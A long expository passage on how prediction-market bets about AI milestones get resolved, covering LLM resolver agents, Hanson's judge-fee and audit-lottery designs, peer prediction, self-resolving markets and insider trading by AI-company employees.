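Bosse and colleagues needed rulings on 1,499 questions, which would have taken an expert about 325 hours at 13 minutes each. They instead used language models that searched the web. Three agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt from the other two. If the three disagreed, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, settled the disagreement.

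The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When most of them still agreed, the fourth agent sided with the majority 74% of the time. The fourth agent produced all five annulments. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. A human expert found four errors in 100, and from this Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

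Some of these mistakes would matter for AI bets. One question was whether a US government department would list new grants on its website between October and December 2025. A Gemini agent looked at the current page, saw that the "last updated" date fell in that period, and resolved the question on that basis. The Opus agent sometimes found archived copies of the page from those months, and when it didn't, it recognised that it couldn't check. AI leaderboards also change over time, so anyone resolving a bet late needs an archived copy.

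The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question required searching a sanctions database that they couldn't operate, and they took the lack of news reports as evidence that nothing had been added. That would be reasonable for a prominent event, but a lack of news is very little evidence about an event the press would be unlikely to report, such as a robot making one omelette in a friend's flat.

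Kota tested whether GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 could correct one another. Each model received the same search results for 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The best single model matched Kalshi's ruling 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this only to 83.4%, because the models often made the same mistakes. When the models debated first, agreement with Kalshi fell to about 76%, because models that had been right adopted the wrong answers of confident models.

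When all three models agreed with high confidence, they matched Kalshi 97.9% of the time. Such cases made up 47% of the questions, and Kota suggests sending the rest to people, which would probably include many AI questions. Agreement was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on questions about companies, and only ten questions in the set were about science and technology. All three models were well behind the best models of 2026, which would probably do better.

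Wen and colleagues gave five models the rules of 259 disputed markets on Polymarket and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, matching UMA's ruling in 89.6% of cases, and GPT-4o with search did worst, at 71.4%. UMA's voters make mistakes, so a model that matches their ruling may still be wrong, and it may have read the arguments that persuaded them. But the results suggest that a trader could ask a good model how a dispute is likely to end.

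The models were much worse at predicting disputes from the rules alone. On a set split evenly between disputed and undisputed events, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from later events and conflicting reports. Mahrous did find more disputes in markets with harder-to-read rules, but a pattern across half a million markets may be of little help in predicting whether a particular market will be disputed.

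Some markets already leave everything to an AI model. In Manifold's *OpenAI (props)*, an AI searches the web, adds options, clarifies the criteria and decides how each option resolves. It has resolved Yes on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 or a later model by 1 July 2026, which was an easy case because companies announce their model releases.

Such resolvers are cheap. Kota cites one built for UMA that is about 90% accurate and costs half a cent per question. A model could also keep searching long after Ana's friend had given up, and might find the engineer's interview. But a better resolver would improve only one of the steps between the robot and the payout. In the example with four steps at 80% each, raising the chance of a correct ruling to 95% would lift *v* from 41% to 49%, and a perfect resolver would lift it only to 51%. Raising *v* further would require someone to test the robot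 and publish the result.

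## Ways to pay for checking, or do without it

Ana and Ben could pay for a test of the robot out of the $400 they have staked. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson worked out rules for this as part of a plan for betting markets on scientific disputes. In one of his examples, Alfred Wegener opens a market on his theory of continental drift in 1915, and a century later a body of geologists, who would expect a fee, rules on it.

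### A judge paid from the pot

In Hanson's design, a bank holds the stakes and issues shares in each possible answer. A judging organisation agrees in advance to give its verdict on a set date, for a fee capped at a percentage of the pot. On that date, the bank deducts the fee from every share. With a 10% fee, a winning share pays 90 cents instead of a dollar.

The fee gives traders a reason to settle before judging. Until then, anyone who holds a Yes share and a No share can return the pair to the bank for a dollar. Afterwards the pair is worth only 90 cents. Suppose Ana holds 400 Yes shares, Ben holds 400 No shares, and both think a Yes ruling is 95% likely. If they wait for the ruling, Ben's shares are worth 0.05 × $360 = $18 and Ana's are worth $342. If Ana buys Ben's shares and returns the pairs, she gets $400, so she would pay him up to $58. Any price between $18 and $58 leaves both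 better off than waiting, and nobody has to test the robot if they trade.

If Ana thinks a Yes is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 40% likely, she values her shares at $324 after the 10% fee and he values his at $216. The total of $540 is more than the $400 they could get by settling, so they go to the judge. With this fee, they settle whenever their probabilities are within about 11 points of each other.

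Hanson's judges can give a graded verdict. If they rule 98% in favour of Yes, for example, each Yes share pays 98% of its full value. They can also postpone a ruling. The fee comes in instalments, and after spending one the judges may wait and ask for a larger sum next time. A judge who finds in 2029 that no laboratory has tried the robot could look again in 2031 instead of ruling No by default.

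To guard against careless or corrupt judges, Hanson adds an appeals market on the same question, which an independent group will judge much later or with a much bigger budget. After the first judges rule, an amount up to a fixed fraction of their fee is spent on appeals shares that back their verdict, and the judges keep those shares. If they ruled Yes because of a staged video, traders who have spotted the trick will push the price of Yes shares back down, and the judges will lose money. They can sell at once, but only at a loss. This works if traders expect the second group to learn more than the first did. If neither group will have the money for a test, the appeals market may only repeat the first mistake.

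### The audit lottery

The fee on a small bet may not cover the cost of a judge. In Hanson's example, John and Mary have each bet $5 on whether it will rain on Monday. The maximum fee is 10%, or $1, but the meteorologist they want as a judge charges $5. The fee would cover that if the pot were $50, so the bank gambles the whole $10 at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. Hanson calls this an audit lottery.

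| | Chance | Pot | Judge's fee | Left for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pot wins the lottery | 20% | $50 | $5 | $45 |
| The pot loses the lottery | 80% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $10 | $1 | $9 |

The average pot is still $10, and the winner gets $9 on average, just as if the meteorologist had agreed to work for $1. But the bet has become much riskier. If the chance of rain is 50%, John's share originally paid $10 half the time, for a mean of $5 and a standard deviation of $5. With the lottery, before the fee, it pays $50 a tenth of the time, so the mean is still $5 but the standard deviation is $15.

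Traders can insure themselves by betting against the pot in the same lottery. John's share is worth $5 before the lottery, and he puts up another $20 at fair odds. If the pot loses, his side bet gains him $5, which replaces the share. If the pot wins, he loses the $20, but his share is now worth $25. Either way he has $5, ignoring the fee. If Mary does the same, their $40 is exactly enough to raise the pot from $10 to $50, so they don't need anyone else to take the other side. Four times out of five they get back what their shares were worth, and one time out of five they have a $50 bet and a meteorologist checks the result.

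Now suppose a proper kitchen test of Ana's robot costs $2,000. The pot has to reach $20,000, so its chance in the lottery is one in 50. Under a No default, a Yes share would be worth about a cent, because the only test that could produce a Yes has a 2% chance of happening. With the lottery, a winning share pays 50 times as much, or $50 before the fee, if the test happens. If the test never errs, a Yes share is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 = 60 cents to Ana before the fee, which matches the 60% chance she gives the robot. The fee lowers the value of Yes and No shares by the same proportion, so a reader can still recover the 60%.

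Hanson concedes that risk aversion limits this approach. Most people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 than a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 billion. Suppose Ana has $1,000, including the $100 she paid for her 400 shares, and is as cautious as the traders in the logarithmic model described earlier. Her shares are worth about $222 to her if somebody is certain to test the robot, but only about $35 with the lottery, although the average payout before the fee is $240 in both cases. To insure the $100 she paid, she would have to put up $4,900, which she doesn't have. Audit lotteries therefore work better when the pot is a fifth or a tenth of what the judge needs than when it is a fiftieth.

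### Trust and vagueness

Hanson expects traders to ask why they should trust the judges. His main answer is that they can choose between markets with different judges. If the same claim keeps trading at 60 cents under one panel and 45 cents under another, traders evidently think at least one panel is biased. Judges could also post a bond that goes to anyone who exposes corruption, or jurors could be chosen at random from people who have never had a stake in the question.

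For badly worded questions, Hanson lets the judges return a verdict of "too vague", and people can make their bets conditional on some other verdict. A "too vague" verdict then annuls those bets, which creates the bias described earlier if vagueness is more likely when one side is right. The approach also fails if the judges can never tell whether more study would settle the matter. A deadline would fix that, but he notes that deadlines have their own disadvantages.

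He also suggests a "clarification lottery", in which a market pays judges to improve hasty wording once it reaches a certain age or size. This avoids spending much on drafting questions that nobody wants to trade. Like Polymarket's clarifications, the new wording could hurt people who traded on the old wording.

### Letting a patron pay

Hanson later argued against charging bettors for tests. In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responds to the writer Scott Alexander's proposal to fund experiments with a tax of roughly 10% on winnings. Hanson objects that few people want to bet on scientific theories, and that those who do would move to untaxed markets if they could. He would rather subsidise the betting. Adding money to the pot is a poor way to do this, because it rewards everyone who bets, including people who have learned nothing.

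Hanson prefers to subsidise an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and changes its price as people trade. In *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (1993), he calls the subsidy an "information prize" because it goes to whoever first moves the price closer to the right answer. In a hypothetical case from his 1990 paper, traders give a 5% chance that a particle, the electron neutrino, weighs more than a certain amount. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement, finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, bets against the neutrino being that heavy, and publishes. It sells its bets as the price falls and makes $400,000.

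Hanson's logarithmic pricing rule shows how large such a subsidy has to be. Someone who moves the price of the correct answer from *q*₀ to *q* gains

b × ln(q / q₀)

where *b* sets the size of the subsidy. Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the robot is at 25 cents. A laboratory that learned for certain that the robot could cook would gain up to $1,386, and one that learned it couldn't would gain up to $288. If 25% is a fair estimate beforehand, a perfect test is worth $562 to the laboratory on average. To make a $2,000 test worthwhile, the patron would need to raise *b* to about $3,560.

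The patron could instead hire a laboratory for that amount. With the subsidy, the patron doesn't have to know which laboratory is good at testing robots, but the laboratory profits only if the market eventually settles on the truth or other traders believe its results. Hanson says in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995) that it is an open question whether the better incentives would be worth the extra cost of wording and judging the questions.

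For questions that no single test can answer, Hanson would bet on what academics will agree on in a century or two, and cancel the bet if they don't agree. The market wouldn't have to pay for research, because it would rely on research that others will do anyway. But if academics agree more easily on a success than on a failure, the bets that aren't cancelled will be skewed towards Yes.

### Testing questions drawn by lot

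An organiser with 50 questions about AI and the money for five tests could draw five by lot, test those and annul the rest. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that honest forecasts remain the best ones when checking is merely possible. Let *a* be the chance of a test and S(r, y) the score for a forecast *r* when the truth is *y*. The expected score is

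a × [p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0)]

The factor *a* changes the size of the expected score but not which forecast maximises it. Under a proper scoring rule, Ana should enter 60%, even though each question has only a one-in-ten chance of being tested. If untested questions resolved No instead, she should enter 6%.

The organiser has to get the companies' agreement before the draw. If companies can refuse a test afterwards, those without a working robot may refuse more often, and annulling their questions pushes Ana's best forecast above her real belief, as with the official kitchen test described earlier. Forecasters should also enter their numbers before the draw, or they will research only the five questions that count. A one-in-ten chance of a reward gives them little reason to do any research, so the prizes need to be about ten times as large. Lehmann notes that proper scoring guarantees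 honesty only for people who are indifferent to risk, and large, rare prizes make that more of a problem.

Random tests can also measure *v*, which can't be worked out from ordinary records of rulings. Suppose 100 questions have closed, 30 with a correct Yes and 70 with a No because nobody reported anything. The organiser tests ten of the 70 at random, using systems that existed at the deadline, and finds that AI had reached the milestone in four cases. At that rate, the 70 would include about 28 unreported successes, so *v* is about 30 / 58, or 0.52. With only ten tests, the 95% range for *v* is wide, from roughly 0.37 to 0.78. Still, an estimate like this would narrow the range of probabilities a reader could infer from the price of a similar question.

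### Paying people to agree

Other designs drop the test and score people against one another. The simplest, called output agreement, pays two people if their answers match. In Lehmann's example, they label a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species is better off writing just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know which kind it is.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, tries to fix this by rewarding each report for how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two roboticists watch a company's video, and both think there is a 60% chance that the robot is genuine. A genuine robot looks convincing to each of them 80% of the time, and a fake one 30% of the time. If the first roboticist finds the robot convincing, she should put the chance that the second will too at 70%. If she doesn't, she should put it at 45%. The organiser therefore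 converts a report of "genuine" into a 70% forecast that the other roboticist will say "genuine", and a report of "fake" into a 45% forecast of the same thing, then scores the forecast with the Brier score used earlier.

If the second roboticist is honest, the first earns most by being honest too. When the video convinces her, saying "genuine" earns 0.79 on average and saying "fake" earns 0.73. When it doesn't, saying "fake" earns 0.75 and saying "genuine" earns 0.69. But if both always say "genuine" without watching, each earns 0.91, against an average of about 0.78 when both are honest. Neither gains by changing her answer alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Both always saying "fake" is another equilibrium, and it also earns each of them slightly more than honesty.

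People do find these equilibria. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers played a simple version of peer prediction. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while a comparison group on fixed pay was more honest. The experiment made gaming easy, because players could see their possible earnings and had many rounds to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured fixed pay.

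The Bayesian truth serum, another well-known method, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Lehmann found that most experiments on it didn't explain the scoring and just told participants that honest answers would maximise their reward. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when they were also given this instruction. People deciding about real money gave 44%. The instruction brought hypothetical answers close to real donations, but it would have worked just as well with any scoring rule that people trusted.

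If an organiser can afford a few real tests, peer prediction may add little. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a wide range of peer-prediction methods, random checking alone needs no more checks to make honesty the best strategy than random checking combined with peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem ignores the effort people put in, and encouraging that effort is much of the purpose of peer prediction. But it accepts that the criticism of peer prediction may be very strong where people can agree on an easily observed clue. For a robot video, that clue could be the company's reputation.

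### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters with good records. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide them into two teams and pay each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should try to do the same.

The bad equilibria are still possible. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these is an equilibrium. Only the last remains one if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and they all expect hard work to lead to the same number.

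Private information is a harder problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything, since 50 people who each have a 10% chance of finding the article will all miss it only 0.5% of the time. That is a fair reply for published articles, but it doesn't help with a result that a developer has kept to itself, because each outsider's chance of finding it may be close to zero.

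In their first experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, that would be known within a month. They scored one group on accuracy and a second on how well it matched a panel of superforecasters, and left a third unscored. The median standardised errors, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The two scored groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the unscored one. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, the group scored on accuracy did somewhat better than the group scored against superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51).

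Lehmann objects that this was an easy version of the method, because participants were predicting the forecasts of people they knew to be more skilled. Two equal teams might behave differently, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

The second experiment did use two strong teams, each with a dozen forecasters. They estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and the two teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, typically by a small amount. But agreement between the teams didn't make them accurate. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000.

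In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions that are hard to score in the usual way. It seems a reasonable way to get careful opinions on such questions. For AI milestones, it would show what well-informed outsiders believe, but they may be wrong precisely when a developer has kept quiet.

### A market settled by its last trader

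Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The final forecast *r* then takes the place of the truth. A trader who changed the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* receives

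r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

times some dollar amount. The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because they come too close to the end for the method to keep them honest.

Suppose Ana raises the forecast for her robot from 40% to 60%, and each unit is worth $100. She gains $16 if the market ends at 70% and loses $16 if it ends at 30%. As long as the last trader knows everything she knew and much more, Ana's best guess of the final forecast is her own belief, so she should report it.

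Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the traders:

- are rational, indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs;
- have separate pieces of evidence that are independent of one another once the truth is fixed;
- each have evidence that is neither worthless nor overwhelming;
- trade far enough from the end.

"Far enough" can mean many traders later. If each trader's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, then by their formula 45 later traders are enough to guarantee that Ana's expectation of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. For comparison, Polymarket's 2026 olympiad market had 99 traders in June.

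Copying earns nothing here, because if everyone repeats the first forecast, *q* equals *q*₀ and every payment is zero. Other bad equilibria remain, such as one in which everyone swaps the meanings of Yes and No, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider them less plausible. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design promising but raises concerns about its assumptions that traders share starting beliefs and don't care about the outcome. It also notes how much power the last trader has.

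For AI, the assumption about evidence may be the weakest, because outsiders often rely on the same press release and so don't have independent evidence. The person with the best evidence may also do badly. Suppose an engineer knows that the robot works and raises the forecast from 40% to 95%, but later traders don't believe her and the market ends at 45%. She loses about $98. If the market had settled on an actual test, she would have won $87. She therefore has reason to keep her forecast close to what others will believe, unless she can show them proof.

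Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests studying mixed systems by adding tests, audits, other people's judgements and outside outcomes one at a time and measuring what each contributes.

### A market that builds its own test

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that traders supply the evidence. Its main example is a bet on which of two AI models is better at some task. Traders also submit test questions with answers, and the market rewards good ones. After collecting a set number of questions, the market calculates the share each model gets right and picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model that scored higher.

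The random choice limits how much anyone can gain by holding back questions. Suppose the market collects 200 questions, and model A gets 70% of them right and model B 60%. The odds depend on a setting called the temperature. At 0.1, A wins 73% of the time, and one more question that only A can answer raises A's odds by about 5%. At 0.02, A wins 99% of the time, but the same question raises its odds by about 28%. A market that reliably picks the better model is therefore easier to influence with a few well-chosen questions.

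This could solve the problem of who writes the test. A language model would check the submissions, and traders could stake money on a challenge. But somebody still has to run both models on every question, so the method suits models that anyone can use and can't settle a bet about an unreleased system.

### Cheaper questions in place of costly ones

Ana and Ben might do better to bet on something easier to check. They could use a simulated benchmark such as LIBERO-10, which cost about $800 per model in the comparison cited earlier, instead of a stranger's kitchen. They would then need to know how well the result predicts performance in real kitchens.

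A proxy like this can settle their disagreement only if they disagree about the proxy. Suppose both think the robot is 70% likely to exist if some model passes the simulation by 2027 and 20% likely if none does. Ana thinks a pass is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 40% likely, which gives their original estimates of 60% and 40% for the robot. They will agree about the robot once they know the simulation's result, whatever it is. Now suppose instead that both think a pass is 50% likely, but Ana would move to 80% after a pass and 40% after a failure, while Ben would move to 60% and 20%. They will be 20 points apart whatever the result, just as they are now.

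Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for good proxies in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project. They recruited 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, argued and proposed questions whose answers might change their minds, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. At the end, the median worried participant put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, so the discussion itself had done little to change their views.

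Resolving one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the two participants used in the calculation. On another measure, at least half the people in each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. Questions on many popular topics, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, did worse.

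The five per cent figure is unsurprising, because people who disagree this strongly are unlikely to have overlooked one question that would settle the matter. Several questions together might do more, but Rosenberg and colleagues can't say how much more because they didn't measure how the answers are related. They also had only 22 participants, and knew of no earlier project that had applied these measures to AI questions. Even so, nobody could expect to collect on a bet that AI will destroy civilisation, whereas a bet on one of these proxies could pay out by 2030.

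A proxy may also need its own test. One of the strongest questions in the project was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The worried participants said that a No by 2030 would make them less worried, because AI would have progressed for several more years without such capabilities becoming apparent. But the question could also resolve No if evaluators had stopped looking or lacked access to the best systems, and then the participants would have less reason to feel reassured.

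## How stakes change testing, reporting and trading

If a market resolves to No by default, No shares pay out when evaluators stop checking whether the milestone has been reached. Traders who hold Yes shares therefore have a reason to want a test, while those who hold No shares have a reason to hope that nobody runs one. But developers hold most of the evidence, and their employees may be betting too.

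### Ten holders and one test

Suppose ten people each hold 1,000 Yes shares on the robot cook. The test that raised *v* from 0.5 to 0.9 was worth $240 to Ana for that many shares, so it is worth $2,400 to the ten together. The test costs $1,000, so nobody buys it alone to gain $240. If all ten split the cost, each would be $140 better off. But anyone who refuses while the other nine pay about $111 each gains the full $240, which economists call free-riding.

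The holders could make pledges that bind only if the total reaches $1,000. If five of them pledge $200 each, they each gain $40 after paying, and none will back out because the test would then not happen. But the five who pledge nothing gain $240 each. Every holder would rather be one of those five, and traders who know each other only as anonymous accounts may never agree on who pays.

Even a cheap test may go unbought. One run of SWE-bench Verified has a median cost of $163. At that price, any of the ten holders would gain by paying for the test, but each would gain more if someone else paid. If they can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, paying and waiting are equally good when each pays with a probability of about 4%, which leaves only a 35% chance that anyone pays. A single holder would certainly have bought the test.

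One trader could get around this by buying shares before paying for the test. A share is worth 30.8 cents without the test and 54.8 cents with it, so someone who bought 5,000 shares at the old price would gain $1,200, enough to pay for the test. But in a small market, buying 5,000 shares would push the price up. At an average of 35 cents a share, the gain would be $990, which wouldn't cover the test. Holders who guessed the plan also wouldn't sell for much less than 54.8 cents. Hanson's judging fee avoids the problem because it applies to every share.

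Each Yes share has a matching No share. If both sides give the robot a 60% chance, the test costs No holders the same $2,400 that it gains Yes holders, so running it leaves the traders as a group $1,000 poorer. The net benefit goes to people who want to know about robots and haven't bet. Someone who held all 10,000 No shares would have more reason to prevent the test than any one Yes holder has to buy it, and could do so by hiring the only suitable laboratory for another job until the deadline. Most No holders needn't do anything, since they win if nobody runs the test by then.

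### What developers test, publish and postpone

How a developer's control over its own test results affects a bet depends on what it hides.

Hiding failures can produce a false Yes. A robot that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. If the company films all ten and publishes only the best one, a robot that usually fails can satisfy a demonstration clause. Christiano's terms for the olympiad market barred this kind of selection. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a Chatbot Arena score earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. Ordinary marketing is enough to explain that choice, without supposing that anyone at Meta had a bet in mind.

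If outsiders expect a company to hide failures, its silence is evidence that its product doesn't work. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that a company's robot can cook and a 70% chance that the company has tested it. If the company would publish any success, silence lowers their estimate that the robot can cook to 31%. If it would also keep half its successes private, their estimate falls only to 49%.

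Hiding or postponing a success lowers *v*. Google delayed announcing its 2025 olympiad result out of consideration for the organisers, and OpenAI planned to keep its gold-medal model in-house for months, though it announced the score immediately. A company whose AI had found a way to break into widely used software would have good reason to say nothing until others had fixed the flaw. Any of these delays can last past a bet's deadline, even if nobody at the company knows the bet exists.

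Timing an announcement to suit a contract is different, because it requires someone with a financial motive. Polymarket's market on Google's Gemini 3.0 model shows how this could happen. According to the terms on Struct, Google had to announce the model and open it to the general public, and a closed beta would not count. The market drew 3,568 traders and $6 million in trades. Google could settle it by choosing a launch date. No sensible company would rearrange a major launch to win a share of $6 million, but an employee might. Someone who held 20,000 Yes shares bought at 20 cents, and who could bring a launch forward from 2 January to 30 December, would make a $16,000 profit. In the cases that have come to light, people apparently bet on dates that their employers had already chosen, and none of these cases shows anyone moving a date to win a bet.

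Some contracts depend entirely on one company's decision. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that this probability was too high to ignore, because traders had real money at risk. But a few executives at Anthropic presumably knew far more than the traders, and could have decided the outcome.

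Contracts on launches and company decisions largely avoid the problem of missing tests. A company normally announces its own products, so *v* is close to 1. But outsiders have to trade against people who may already know the answer.

### Bets from inside AI companies

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as The Information reported.

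Larger bets had preceded the launch of OpenAI's web browser earlier that year. Thirteen accounts opened in the 40 hours before the launch bet a total of $309,486 on its date. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays this figure from Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts across several OpenAI products. Flagged bets are not proof of inside information. A trader may have followed a leak or copied someone else, and anyone who searches for winning bets afterwards will find some that were lucky. Still, luck is a poor explanation for 13 new accounts betting on the same launch within two days.

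OpenAI has fired at least one employee over such bets. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff in early 2026 that the employee had used confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether Unusual Whales flagged them.

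In the biggest case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Most of the publicity has been about bets on Google's annual list of the most-searched people, which is not an AI milestone. But Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account in the case, AlphaRaccoon, had also made more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention the Gemini bets.

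*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes an alleged scheme in which Spagnuolo first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would top the list, then placed new bets when Google's internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Google put Spagnuolo on leave, called the betting a serious breach of its policies, and said the employee had used a tool "available to all employees". If so, a very large number of people could have made the same bets.

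For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses and found that few had explicit rules about prediction markets. One exception was OpenAI, which had recently updated its policy to ban employees from using confidential information to bet.

The exchanges have become stricter too. Polymarket rewrote its rules to bar trading by anyone who might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome, which would cover many employees of AI companies. Kalshi banned two people in early 2026, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California. By August it was trying to show that it could police insider trading (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). These bans are easier to enforce against someone who bets under their own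 name than against a new, anonymous account.

### What US law covers

The Commodity Exchange Act is the main US law on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), treats prediction-market contracts as swaps, a kind of derivative the Act covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) warns that, on that view, an employee who trades on an employer's secrets can break the law even if the employer has nothing to do with finance. Spagnuolo faces one criminal charge under the Act, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and charges of wire fraud and money laundering that each carry up to 20. The CFTC has also brought a civil case.

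Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the criminal charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again quoting Wired, gives three of their arguments:

- A bet on the most-searched person is not a swap. If it were, a bet on a local ping-pong match could be one too.
- US law doesn't apply, because Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich and using a site that a Panama-based company runs and that is banned in the United States.
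- The internal data had no commercial value to Google.

The first argument could matter for every AI contract, because if a bet on search rankings isn't a swap, a bet on a benchmark score or a launch date may not be one either. The third argument would be harder to make about an unreleased AI model, since rivals would value knowing what it can do and when it will come out.

Another court may reach the first question sooner. Prosecutors have charged a special forces soldier who made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fisher (2026) reports in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that the soldier had helped plan Maduro's capture. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that the case is due to go to trial in New York, with no decision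 yet on whether the bets were swaps.

Without waiting for the courts, the CFTC proposed rules in October 2026 to confirm that it alone has authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). Another rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it easier to connect a well-timed bet on a CFTC-regulated exchange to the trader's employer. It may do little about Polymarket's main site, where the suspicious bets on OpenAI and Google took place.

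### Would insiders make the price more accurate?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, used to welcome people with inside knowledge. He said in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". The argument has some merit for a milestone that nobody has tested in public. An engineer who has watched the robot cooking already has the evidence, so nobody needs to pay $1,000 for it. If she also knows that the company will publish a film next month, she can buy Yes shares until the price nears a dollar, and everyone else learns from the price that something has happened.

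But the engineer bets on the ruling, which may not reflect what the robot can do. Suppose she knows that the robot works and that the company will keep it secret until after the deadline. Yes shares are then almost worthless, so she sells. If her sales push the price from 30.8 cents to 5 cents, a reader who still puts *v* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.02 will infer a 6% chance that the robot exists. The price now forecasts the ruling more accurately, but it is a much worse guide to the robot's abilities.

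Critics can object that insider trading is unfair because the insider profits at the expense of someone who didn't have the same information and couldn't have got it. Defenders can reply that people who bet against strangers accept that some will know more. That reply is reasonable when the other person has done better research or paid for a test, but less convincing when they work for the company that will decide the outcome.

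A public market can also reveal an employer's secrets to people other than the traders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), a non-profit research group, identified 152 Polymarket accounts that had made a total of $8 million on military events. Most of the money came from large bets at long odds by new accounts. Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026) reports that two people copied one such bet, on US action in Iran, with bets of $200,000 and $100,000 hours before the bombing began. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) argues that if speculators can spot such bets in time, so can foreign intelligence agencies. By the same reasoning, a rival company could have watched the 13 new accounts and guessed when OpenAI's browser was coming.

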